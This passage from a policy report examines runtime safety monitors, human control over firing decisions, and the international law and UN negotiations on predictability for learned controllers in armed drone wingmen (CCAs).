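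A monitor that overrides a learned controller to prevent a collision can also cause the mission to fail. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), when a supervisor sometimes overrode a learned drone navigator to avoid other traffic, the navigator failed about 47 per cent of the missions it would otherwise have completed. Navigators designed to expect interruptions failed 24 to 38 per cent of such missions. The override may leave the drone somewhere its policy would never have gone, so the policy faces a distribution shift when it regains control.

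Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, found a case where overriding a learned policy's actions barely helped. Their simulated delivery drones used the policy to speed up or slow down around each other while an adversary corrupted their satellite positions. One filter checked each action against the worst positions consistent with the data and replaced any that looked unsafe one second ahead. At its most cautious setting, when the corruption was slight, it replaced nearly every action without making the drones safer. Zongo and Wei think the filter disrupted sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned to make over many steps.

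Another filter fed the worst-case positions to the policy, which then chose the action. This reduced near-collisions by 90 per cent on average, from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, but increased them from 0.02 to 0.08 when the satellite signals were good. The filter offers no guarantee of its own because it relies on the policy to respond appropriately. An air force may therefore have to choose between a filter that performs better in experiments and one whose guarantee it can show to a regulator.

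Better safety filters may keep a learned controller within limits with less correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for future corrections as well as the current one. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, it roughly halved the average amount of correction.

Developers should also publish how often the monitor intervenes, because this indicates which software is flying the aircraft. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. At that rate, a good safety record is mostly evidence of how well the backup controller works.

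### Limits on an armed aircraft

The same method can enforce limits on where an armed aircraft flies, how long it stays and when it can fire. It is not public which of the following limits American CCAs enforce, or how.

| Limit | What the monitor checks | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Distance to the boundary, minus the distance needed to turn | Turn back |
| Friendly aircraft | Separation, minus the distance needed to stop closing | Turn away |
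| Mission time | Time left, minus the flight time home | Return |
| Weapon release | Whether every condition for firing holds | Keep the weapon locked |
| Radio link | Time since the last valid message | Lock the weapons and return |

The margins can be large. A jet flying at 250 metres per second in a level turn with 60 degrees of bank has a turn radius of about 3.7 kilometres. If it is heading straight for the boundary, it has to start turning 15 seconds before it would reach it. In a permitted area of 60 by 40 kilometres, 28 per cent of the space is within 3.7 kilometres of an edge. Similarly, a jet with a 40-minute limit that is 100 kilometres from home has to leave after about 33 minutes.

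A weapon lock is easier to guarantee, because the aircraft can almost always keep a missile on board. The lock could allow a release only if the aircraft is inside its area, no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, the time limit has not passed and a person has given permission. It should be separate from the learned software, so that no output of the network can open it. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that researchers trained and tested agents to respect weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. That training makes a violation less likely, whereas a lock can block the release. The lock has no effect after a missile has left the aircraft, and many missiles cannot turn back.

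An aircraft that loses its radio link on the ground can safely shut down, but a jet that shuts down in flight will crash. Returning home is usually safer, though it lets an enemy end the mission by jamming the link, and the route back has to avoid friendly air defences that may not recognise the aircraft.

Limits can also conflict. Singletary and colleagues combine several limits by using the safety function with the lowest value. But suppose a jet is approaching a national border with a friendly fighter close beside it, on the side it would turn towards. If the monitor acts too late, the jet has to cross the border or risk hitting the fighter. Zongo and Wei's action filter would pick the action that breaks its safety condition least. With two limits, someone has to decide in advance how many metres across the border are as bad as one metre too close to the fighter.

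### Boundaries that no instrument can measure

A monitor is only as accurate as its sensors. If an enemy falsifies a jet's satellite position by five kilometres, the monitor will enforce a boundary five kilometres from the real one. It offers little protection if it uses the same false data as the policy. Zongo and Wei allowed for false positions and speeds but assumed that headings were correct, and they acknowledge that an adversary who could falsify headings could defeat their filter. Independent sensors, such as inertial instruments that need no outside signal, make such deception harder.

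The backup manoeuvre also has to be safe, which is harder to ensure in combat than in training. Levelling the wings and pulling up keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, but it also lets an enemy behind the jet predict its path. The enemy could force the jet down until the system activates. Turning off the monitor in combat would remove this weakness, but it would also remove the protection.

Like a formal proof, a monitor needs a limit that engineers can write down, but the aircraft must also be able to measure whether it is within that limit. Even for test flights, which involve no enemy, formal safety requirements may be difficult to write or incomplete, according to *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025). The paper instead uses simulated flights to calibrate warnings for the pilot.

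A monitor can enforce some protections for civilians. For example, it can use a hospital's coordinates to block any release aimed within a kilometre of it. But the monitor has no comparable measurement of whether a person standing beside a truck is a civilian. Requiring the recognition software to be 99 per cent confident before it unlocks a weapon would not guarantee a correct identification, because the software's confidence score can be high when it is wrong.

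A monitor is even less able to check proportionality, because that requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. No sensor measures the two on a common scale, and the advantage can disappear if the battle moves elsewhere. A monitor can enforce that judgement, for instance by allowing attacks in one valley for the next ten minutes, but a person has to make it first and withdraw the permission if the situation changes.

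## What can a human commander control during the mission?

A monitor can keep an aircraft inside a boundary, but people have to choose the boundary, and they can also make other decisions themselves. Before the flight, a commander decides whether to launch, where the aircraft may go and for how long, and which targets it may attack. The commander usually has time then to study a map or ask a lawyer. During the flight, someone may decide whether the aircraft fires at a particular target and whether to call off the attack or the whole mission.

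There are three ways to control the decision to fire. If a person must approve each attack, the aircraft holds fire until it receives approval. If a person supervises with a veto, the aircraft fires unless someone stops it, so it will attack if nobody responds. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of these "human-on-the-loop" weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while an operator who can override them looks on. If a commander only sets limits in advance, the aircraft attacks whatever fits them without further approval. Under a veto or advance limits, the aircraft can attack without a person's approval, so it counts as an autonomous weapon system.

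A single mission can combine these methods. A pilot might limit an aircraft's movements, keep the power to recall it and approve each missile launch. How much the pilot can approve depends mainly on the time available.

### The time available

In the dogfights of September 2023, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a reported 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second). If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting. A controller that acts fifty times a second makes about 57 decisions in that time. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal they are expecting, and longer to choose between options. Nobody can approve individual manoeuvres at this speed, and a veto would arrive after most of the manoeuvre was over. The pilot can only control such a pass beforehand, for example by setting a minimum distance between the aircraft.

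*Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) proposes that Congress guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, because an operator with less time may rubber-stamp the software's choice. Two jets closing at 1,760 feet per second cover 8,800 feet in five seconds. In a close gun fight, an autonomous aircraft would have to request permission long before it was clear whether it would have a shot.

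Missiles fired at long range give the pilot more time to decide. Suppose a CCA detects an enemy 100 kilometres away, the two aircraft close at the same 1,200 miles per hour (536 metres per second), and the CCA has to fire by the time they are 50 kilometres apart, 93 seconds later. If tracking and identifying the target take 20 seconds and the radio messages take 3, the pilot has 70 seconds to decide, which is enough to look at the evidence and ask a question.

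A pilot who commands several aircraft has less time for each decision. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports proposed ratios of three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. If every CCA requests approval for a different target at the same moment, the pilot has about 23 seconds per request with three CCAs and less than 9 with eight. The pilot also has to fly the fighter, possibly under fire.

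### Who decides on weapons release

The US Air Force says that its CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. Its announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. The announcement also quotes a general saying that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if a person chooses the target and the software handles the remaining steps. They would be harder to reconcile if the parameters described a class of targets, because the software would then choose which aircraft to attack.

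The July 2026 test seems to have followed the narrower reading. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes an executive at the manufacturer, Anduril, who said that the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the YFQ-44A fired. The target existed only as data, so the test did not show whether the operator could have recognised a wrong target. A second type of CCA, the YFQ-42A, has since fired the same kind of missile, as Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

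In October 2026, a fighter pilot commanded one of this programme's CCAs in flight for the first time. The Air Force described the F-22 pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The CCA's software interpreted these directives and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Stassis (2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A year earlier, another F-22 pilot had used a tablet to command an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, over Nevada (Defense One, 2025, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*).

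It is not public what the directives were, which parts of the software were learned, or how often the aircraft did something the pilot had not expected. The last figure would be the most useful for judging control, because a high-level order leaves a lot for the software to interpret. A CCA told to protect the fighter might stay between it and the enemy, or fly ahead and attack. Both are reasonable interpretations of the order, and a pilot who expects one and gets the other has lost some control even though the aircraft obeyed.

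### When the enemy jams the link

A pilot can approve or veto an attack, or recall the weapon, only while the radio works. An enemy has good reason to jam it, and crews may stop transmitting to stay hidden. Without radio contact, each of these controls fails in a different way.

| Control over firing | What happens without the link |
|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | The aircraft cannot fire, so jamming disarms it |
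| Supervision with a veto | The aircraft can fire and nobody can stop it |
| Limits set in advance | The aircraft continues under its old limits, and nobody can tighten them |

The Air Force says that the operator keeps command of a CCA "at all times". That cannot be true while an enemy is jamming the link, and the announcement does not mention jamming. If the aircraft holds its fire until the link returns, the human still decides about every shot, but the enemy can take a CCA out of the fight without hitting it. If it keeps firing, the human controls its shots only when the enemy is not jamming the link. Allowing it to fire without the link might take little more than a change of settings, and a force that is losing aircraft to jamming would be tempted to make that change.

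Permission that expires is a compromise. Suppose a pilot gives a CCA permission to attack one designated enemy aircraft, and the permission lasts for 30 seconds. If jamming starts immediately afterwards, the CCA can still take the shot, but it cannot look for another target, and it has to stop after 30 seconds. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second can travel 7.5 kilometres in that time, but 150 kilometres in ten minutes. If the permission lasts for ten minutes, a decision that was sound at the start may therefore be badly out of date by the end. The commander has to base the duration on how quickly the situation could change, as well as how long the CCA needs.

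Recall also needs a default for when messages are jammed. If the monitor sends the aircraft home after a set time without a valid message, the commander at least knows when the mission will end.

### What the commander has to know

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how a system works a mental model. A commander's mental model of a learned controller has to cover practical matters such as what the aircraft can detect, how it interprets each order, what makes it break off an attack, what it does without radio contact, and in which conditions nobody has tested it. The model doesn't need to include the controller's weights.

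In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the X-62A, says that operators have to build a basis for trust over time through simulations and exercises. Practice should help, but only with the software version that the pilots practised with. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brigadier General David Epperson, commander of the Air Force Warfare Center, says the service expects to learn how changes to the companies' mission software affect the controlling pilot, and how to train crews for them. A pilot who has learned over fifty flights that the aircraft always breaks off at a certain range may still rely on this after an update has changed it, and could be worse off than a newcomer who is still watching what the aircraft does.

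Explanations can also lead people to trust a system too much. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with a computer aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Those who also learned why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, including when that trust was unwarranted. A briefing on a CCA's known weaknesses might therefore make a pilot less careful, unless it also explains how to recognise them during a flight.

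### Do supervisors catch mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without checking it against other evidence. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they knew the gauges were always accurate.

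These numbers suggest that human approval might achieve little. If software proposes 1,000 attacks and 10 of them are mistakes, an operator who accepts 65 per cent of the mistakes will stop only three or four. Real operators have more training than students, but experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures they could have noticed, and nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning that other instruments did not support.

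A little knowledge of AI may make automation bias worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with some knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result may not hold for air crews, but it suggests that a short introductory course may be poor preparation for commanding a CCA.

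A heavy workload further reduces the chance of catching mistakes. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. This does not show that a pilot could handle 12 CCAs, because the missiles followed plans and the operators sat at desks with nobody attacking them.

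Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference in December 2026 that the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. Cropsey wants the decisions that reach the pilot to be simple and intuitive. That would reduce the pilot's workload, but a display that hides uncertainty to keep a choice simple also removes the evidence the pilot would need to disagree with the software.

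None of these experiments involved real combat or a wingman whose behaviour was learned. The best evidence of how such supervision fails in war comes from an older weapon whose software mostly followed written rules.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry, which is far longer than a dogfight allows. The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising general kinds of threat, with little on spotting false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

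A minute to decide was therefore not enough to make the crew's approval meaningful. They had no independent way to check the target, because the electronic identification had failed, and they did not know how broad the software's criteria for an incoming anti-radar missile were. Those criteria were written down, so someone could have explained them to the crew in advance. A learned classifier might have no such criteria to explain, only statistics on how often it was wrong in tests.

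In the second shootdown, which killed an American pilot, the crew was mistaken about the state of the system. They had full authority over the launch but triggered it unknowingly when they brought the system to "ready" while it was in automatic mode. A pilot could make the same kind of mistake with a CCA if an order has different effects in different modes, whether or not the CCA's software is learned.

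The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. Those changes have to be made together, because an extra approval button alone would have done little to protect the Tornado when a person had already approved that shot.

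Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a human mistake made without any such software. While leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos received consistent evidence from radio intercepts, sniper reports and a machine-gun team, and gave permission to fire. The platoon fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make these decisions in ground combat, with software that identifies contradictions in the evidence. This is a more useful role for software than recommending a target and waiting for approval.

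### Tracking and tracing

If a person can press the button without having control, control must consist of something else. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for control, adapted from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control their actions if the actions come from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

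The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the reason for an attack disappears, the system's behaviour should change. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate it. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

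On this account, human approval of each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient. An operator approved the shot that brought down the Tornado, yet the case fails both conditions. The Patriot responded to a flight path that resembled a missile's, when what mattered was whether the object was hostile. The operator did not understand how easily the software could make that mistake.

Limits set in advance on a learned controller can satisfy the tracking condition for some decisions. Suppose a commander orders a CCA to attack any of four bombers heading for a city, inside a set area of open sea, until 14:40. The commander usually has no moral reason to prefer a left turn to a right one there, so it does not matter that the controller's turns respond only to what its training rewarded. But if the bombers turn for home at 14:20, the reason for attacking them may be gone. A human pilot would probably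 notice. The CCA will keep attacking until 14:40 unless the limits cover this case, its training happened to cover it, or the commander can still contact the aircraft.

Tracking therefore weakens as the permission to attack gets longer and broader, and as more of the relevant reasons depend on things no sensor measures. A short permission for one designated aircraft leaves little time for those reasons to change.

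Tracing is difficult for a different reason. It calls for one person who understands both the policy and the mission. The engineer knows how the policy was trained but not what the mission is for, while the commander knows the mission but may know little about the policy, so their combined knowledge may not be enough. An air force could try to train commanders to meet the condition by having them fly many simulated missions with the exact version they will use and study the conditions in which it failed. They still wouldn't know why the aircraft turns left, but drivers control cars without understanding engines. A commander who knows the policy's limits, its failure rates and the gaps in its tests may likewise understand enough to take responsibility for where the aircraft goes.

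This argument is less convincing for target recognition. A commander can work out the worst a jet can do inside an area of empty sea, but not which unfamiliar aircraft a network will mistake for a bomber. Advance limits can plausibly meet both conditions for manoeuvring and for attacks on a target that a person has already identified, but they meet them much less well when the software chooses among unidentified aircraft.

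Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how much responsiveness or understanding is enough, so an air force and its critics could both accept the two conditions and still disagree about whether a particular jet meets them. The conditions are still useful for examining what the commander knew and what could have changed the aircraft's behaviour, which a count of human approvals leaves out.

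### The objection that control loses the fight

"If the human is in the loop, you will lose," Kendall told a defence forum in December 2023, as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He argued that people can watch what the AI does but will lose if they try to intervene, because it acts so much faster. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says human review may be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage, and questions whether the people supposedly in the loop are doing anything.

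For manoeuvres at close range, the arithmetic supports Kendall. But decisions about launch, area and permitted targets cause no delay during the fight, because the commander has already made them. Only the approval to fire causes a delay. In the long-range example, a pilot who takes ten seconds to approve gives up 5.4 kilometres of distance, and an enemy who does not wait can launch a missile ten seconds earlier, which could decide the fight. The pilot can avoid most of the delay by designating the target at 100 kilometres and letting the software choose when to fire, but the shot then relies on a judgement that may be 93 seconds old.

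This does not work against many fast attackers at once. Breaking Defense (2024) notes that air defence systems such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have long had fully automatic modes for threats that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. ARI's five-second proposal therefore excludes time-critical defensive systems and lets commanders waive the rule. In a war against an enemy with equally fast aircraft, almost any engagement might qualify for a waiver.

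Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* reports that Kendall went further in July 2026, saying that people should "let the AI do it" once they are confident that AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where there are few objects to confuse. But the Tornado was also misidentified in the air, and no public test has shown that a learned system can tell friend from enemy while someone is trying to deceive it. Until one does, Kendall's condition is a reason to let software fly the aircraft but have a person choose the target.

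## What do law and military policy require of a weapon's predictability?

A commander who lets software fly an armed aircraft, and perhaps choose its targets, still has legal duties that depend on foresight. The most important are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty central to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The Protocol obliges people to judge before an attack what the attack will do, but it has no separate rule that a weapon must be predictable.

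### Which duties need foresight?

Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires. A biological weapon is the usual example, because the disease can spread to civilians. Limiting a weapon's effects does not always require predicting its behaviour. The effects of a jet with two missiles and a short range are limited over empty ocean, even if nobody can predict how it will fight, but they might not be over a city.

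The article also prohibits attacks that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Article 57, on precautions, forbids commanders to launch such an attack. Commanders therefore have to forecast an attack's effects, but only its effects. Suppose a commander wants to send a CCA against a bomber near a coastal town. In 1,000 simulated fights in similar places, wreckage or stray missiles hit the town 50 times, killing an average of two people each time. The expected harm is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 deaths, and the commander can weigh that against the value of stopping the bomber without knowing which way the CCA will turn.

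If no relevant tests exist, the share of fights that hit the town could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the expected harm anything from 0 to 2 deaths. A commander who cannot narrow that range has little basis for the judgement that Article 57 requires, although the Protocol does not prescribe any calculation.

Other parts of Article 57 come closer to requiring people to foresee how a weapon will behave. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When software picks the target, they can verify this only by knowing what the software will accept as a target. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A commander who expects to lose radio contact therefore needs to know in advance what would make the aircraft break off the attack by itself.

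These rules apply less fully to fights between aircraft than to attacks on the ground. Under Article 49, they cover air warfare that may affect civilians on land, so they apply when wreckage could fall on the town. For other operations in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in line with the other rules of air warfare. An airliner over the open sea has legal protection, but the Protocol gives less detail about what a commander must do to avoid hitting it.

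The ICRC also emphasizes effects. In September 2026, it told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that humans must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction. On this reading, a learned controller can be lawful even if its turns surprise everyone. It can also be unlawful despite making only foreseeable turns, if nobody knows what is on the ground below the fight.

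### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review probably requires the most foresight about a weapon's behaviour, because reviewers have to consider all its expected uses before any attack is planned, while a commander judges one attack in a known place. For a conventional bomb, reviewers can study its accuracy and the size of its blast. The effects of a learned controller depend on what it does in each situation, so they need evidence of its behaviour in many situations.

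That evidence applies to only one version of the software. Suppose reviewers approve target-recognition software that correctly identifies 95 per cent of enemy fighters and mistakes one airliner in 1,000 for a fighter. Engineers then retrain it to recognise a new enemy aircraft. It now identifies 97 per cent of fighters but mistakes one airliner in 100 for a fighter, ten times the previous rate. Its developers might reasonably report an improvement, but the reviewers based their approval on error rates that no longer apply.

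Requiring a full legal review after every change would be impractical for developers who retrain their agents almost daily, as the X-62A's did. States in the UN talks therefore discussed which changes should trigger a review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use that standard, according to the transcript of the 2 September session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine argued that new and modified weapons need separate clauses, and called the clause on modified weapons a safeguard against misuse.

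Neither word is enough in practice, because an air force often cannot tell whether retraining has had a material impact until it has tested the new version. Even in software that only flies the aircraft, a change that makes turns smoother could matter legally if the new policy also tends to move fights 20 kilometres further inland, because that changes what lies below them. It would be sensible to run a fixed set of tests on every version and consult lawyers when a result relevant to civilians changes by more than an agreed amount. This would not work for a policy that learns during a mission, because the policy would change between the last test and the shot.

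It may also be unclear what the reviewers should examine. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers networks in which one sensor detects a target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks. The combination can change with the circumstances, so reviewers may not be able to determine in advance what the weapon system consists of. A radar that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could need its own review. CCAs that share tracks with fighters and one another would raise the same question about what to review.

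The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, so they have not accepted these duties by treaty. The ICRC regards the Protocol's main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states, but states disagree about how much of the Protocol is customary. Ukraine told the UN talks that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none.

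### Predictability in the UN drafts

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has led the discussions since 2017. It adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a single state can block wording it opposes. In 2023, the convention's members asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

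The December 2025 draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This wording is close to Article 51 but adds "anticipated". Another clause asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

The second clause would have restricted a learned controller less than its wording suggests, because mission parameters are matters like the permitted targets and area. A CCA that kept learning how to turn, while its targets and area stayed the same, might have complied even though it no longer behaved as it had in testing. If engineers had retrained it overnight, their work would have counted as human intervention. Only the separate clause on modifications would have covered either case.

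The December draft did not require the weapon itself to be predictable. In January 2026, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, consulted observers, who include campaigners, international organisations and states outside the convention. Some of them complained that the draft left out language the group had already agreed on about predictability, traceability and reliability, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Some also objected to the word "significantly" and to the draft treating legal reviews as recommendations.

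The draft report of July 2026 restored the language, requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how autonomous weapons operate, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". On 1 September, with four days of talks left, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed these provisions among those states should preserve.

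### The last week of talks

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an account of the final session in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already use the terms. The university defined predictability as the ability to form reliable expectations of a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. This supports the sceptics' view that the clause was new law, because the definition covers behaviour while Article 51 covers only effects.

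Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that, but that weapons still had to be predictable. One possible compromise was to qualify the word "predictable". The chair's latest suggestions had left out "adequately", and Australia, France and Singapore wanted to restore it or use "sufficiently" instead. The United Kingdom also proposed "sufficiently predictable", but noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state present, called the requirement "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user wants a reliable and predictable weapon.

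A tester could not have worked out from an adverb how many failure-free trials are enough, but law often uses such words. Article 57 itself requires "feasible" precautions, and military lawyers apply that requirement without a number.

Israel and the United States also opposed the prohibition on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foresight of the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use, because surprises are common in war. On this view, the clause demanded more than existing law. The United States argued that the clause duplicated another one, under which states may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with international law, which would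 mean that it demanded nothing more than existing law.

Israel's objection has some support in the text of Article 51, which mentions only limits. It is less convincing against the draft as a whole, because the draft required anticipation only "as required by IHL", and the proportionality rule already obliges attackers to form an expectation. Austria told the meeting that the clause had long been in the draft, that no delegation had previously objected to it, and that it fully reflected existing duties.

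### What survived on 4 September

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The magazine compared it with the chair's draft of 5 June and found that the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" no longer appeared.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | June 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | Deleted |
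| Predictability and reliability of the weapon | No | Yes | Deleted |
| Review of modified weapons | Yes | Yes | Deleted |
| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Yes | Yes | Deleted |
| No major change to mission parameters without a human | Yes | Yes | Reported deleted, but see below |
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |

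It is unclear whether the clause on mission parameters survived. 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions. But in a United Nations transcript from a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". That comment would make little sense if the paragraph did not address mission parameters, so a weaker version of the clause may have survived.

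The report also kept some requirement for foresight. When In den Bosch presented it a week later, he described measures to reduce risk that rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For a CCA, this would mean knowing roughly what harm it might do under jamming or over a town, but the air force would not have to show that the aircraft's behaviour in those conditions is predictable. The wording on legal reviews may have become firmer, since Türkiye counted that paragraph among those using "must", whereas the December draft had used "should".

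The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" was among the most disputed. In March, the United States had refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Israel thought the old phrase suggested continuing human control while a weapon operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs. Because "human" no longer modifies "control", a run-time monitor that keeps a CCA inside its area can more easily count as control. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human, a requirement that a monitor meets only in the sense that a person chose its limits.

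The report also defines the weapons it covers as combinations of weapons and technology that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose. The text distinguishes an attack on a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one particular formation, from an attack on a class of targets among which the software chooses. Ordering a CCA to attack four bombers that a pilot has designated would seem to be the first kind of attack, and ordering it to attack any enemy fighter in an area the second. It is less clear whether the definition covers an aircraft that waits for a pilot's approval but is capable of firing without it after a change of settings.

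### Two more years

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, by which time support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025, Brazil had declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By September 2026 more than 70 states backed this, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

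*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The support of 98 states was not enough because the decision required consensus. On 20 November, the parties decided that the expert group should keep working on a text until 2028. They left it to the group to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The group could put predictability back into the text during those two years, but the states that removed it would still have to agree.

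### Is existing law enough?

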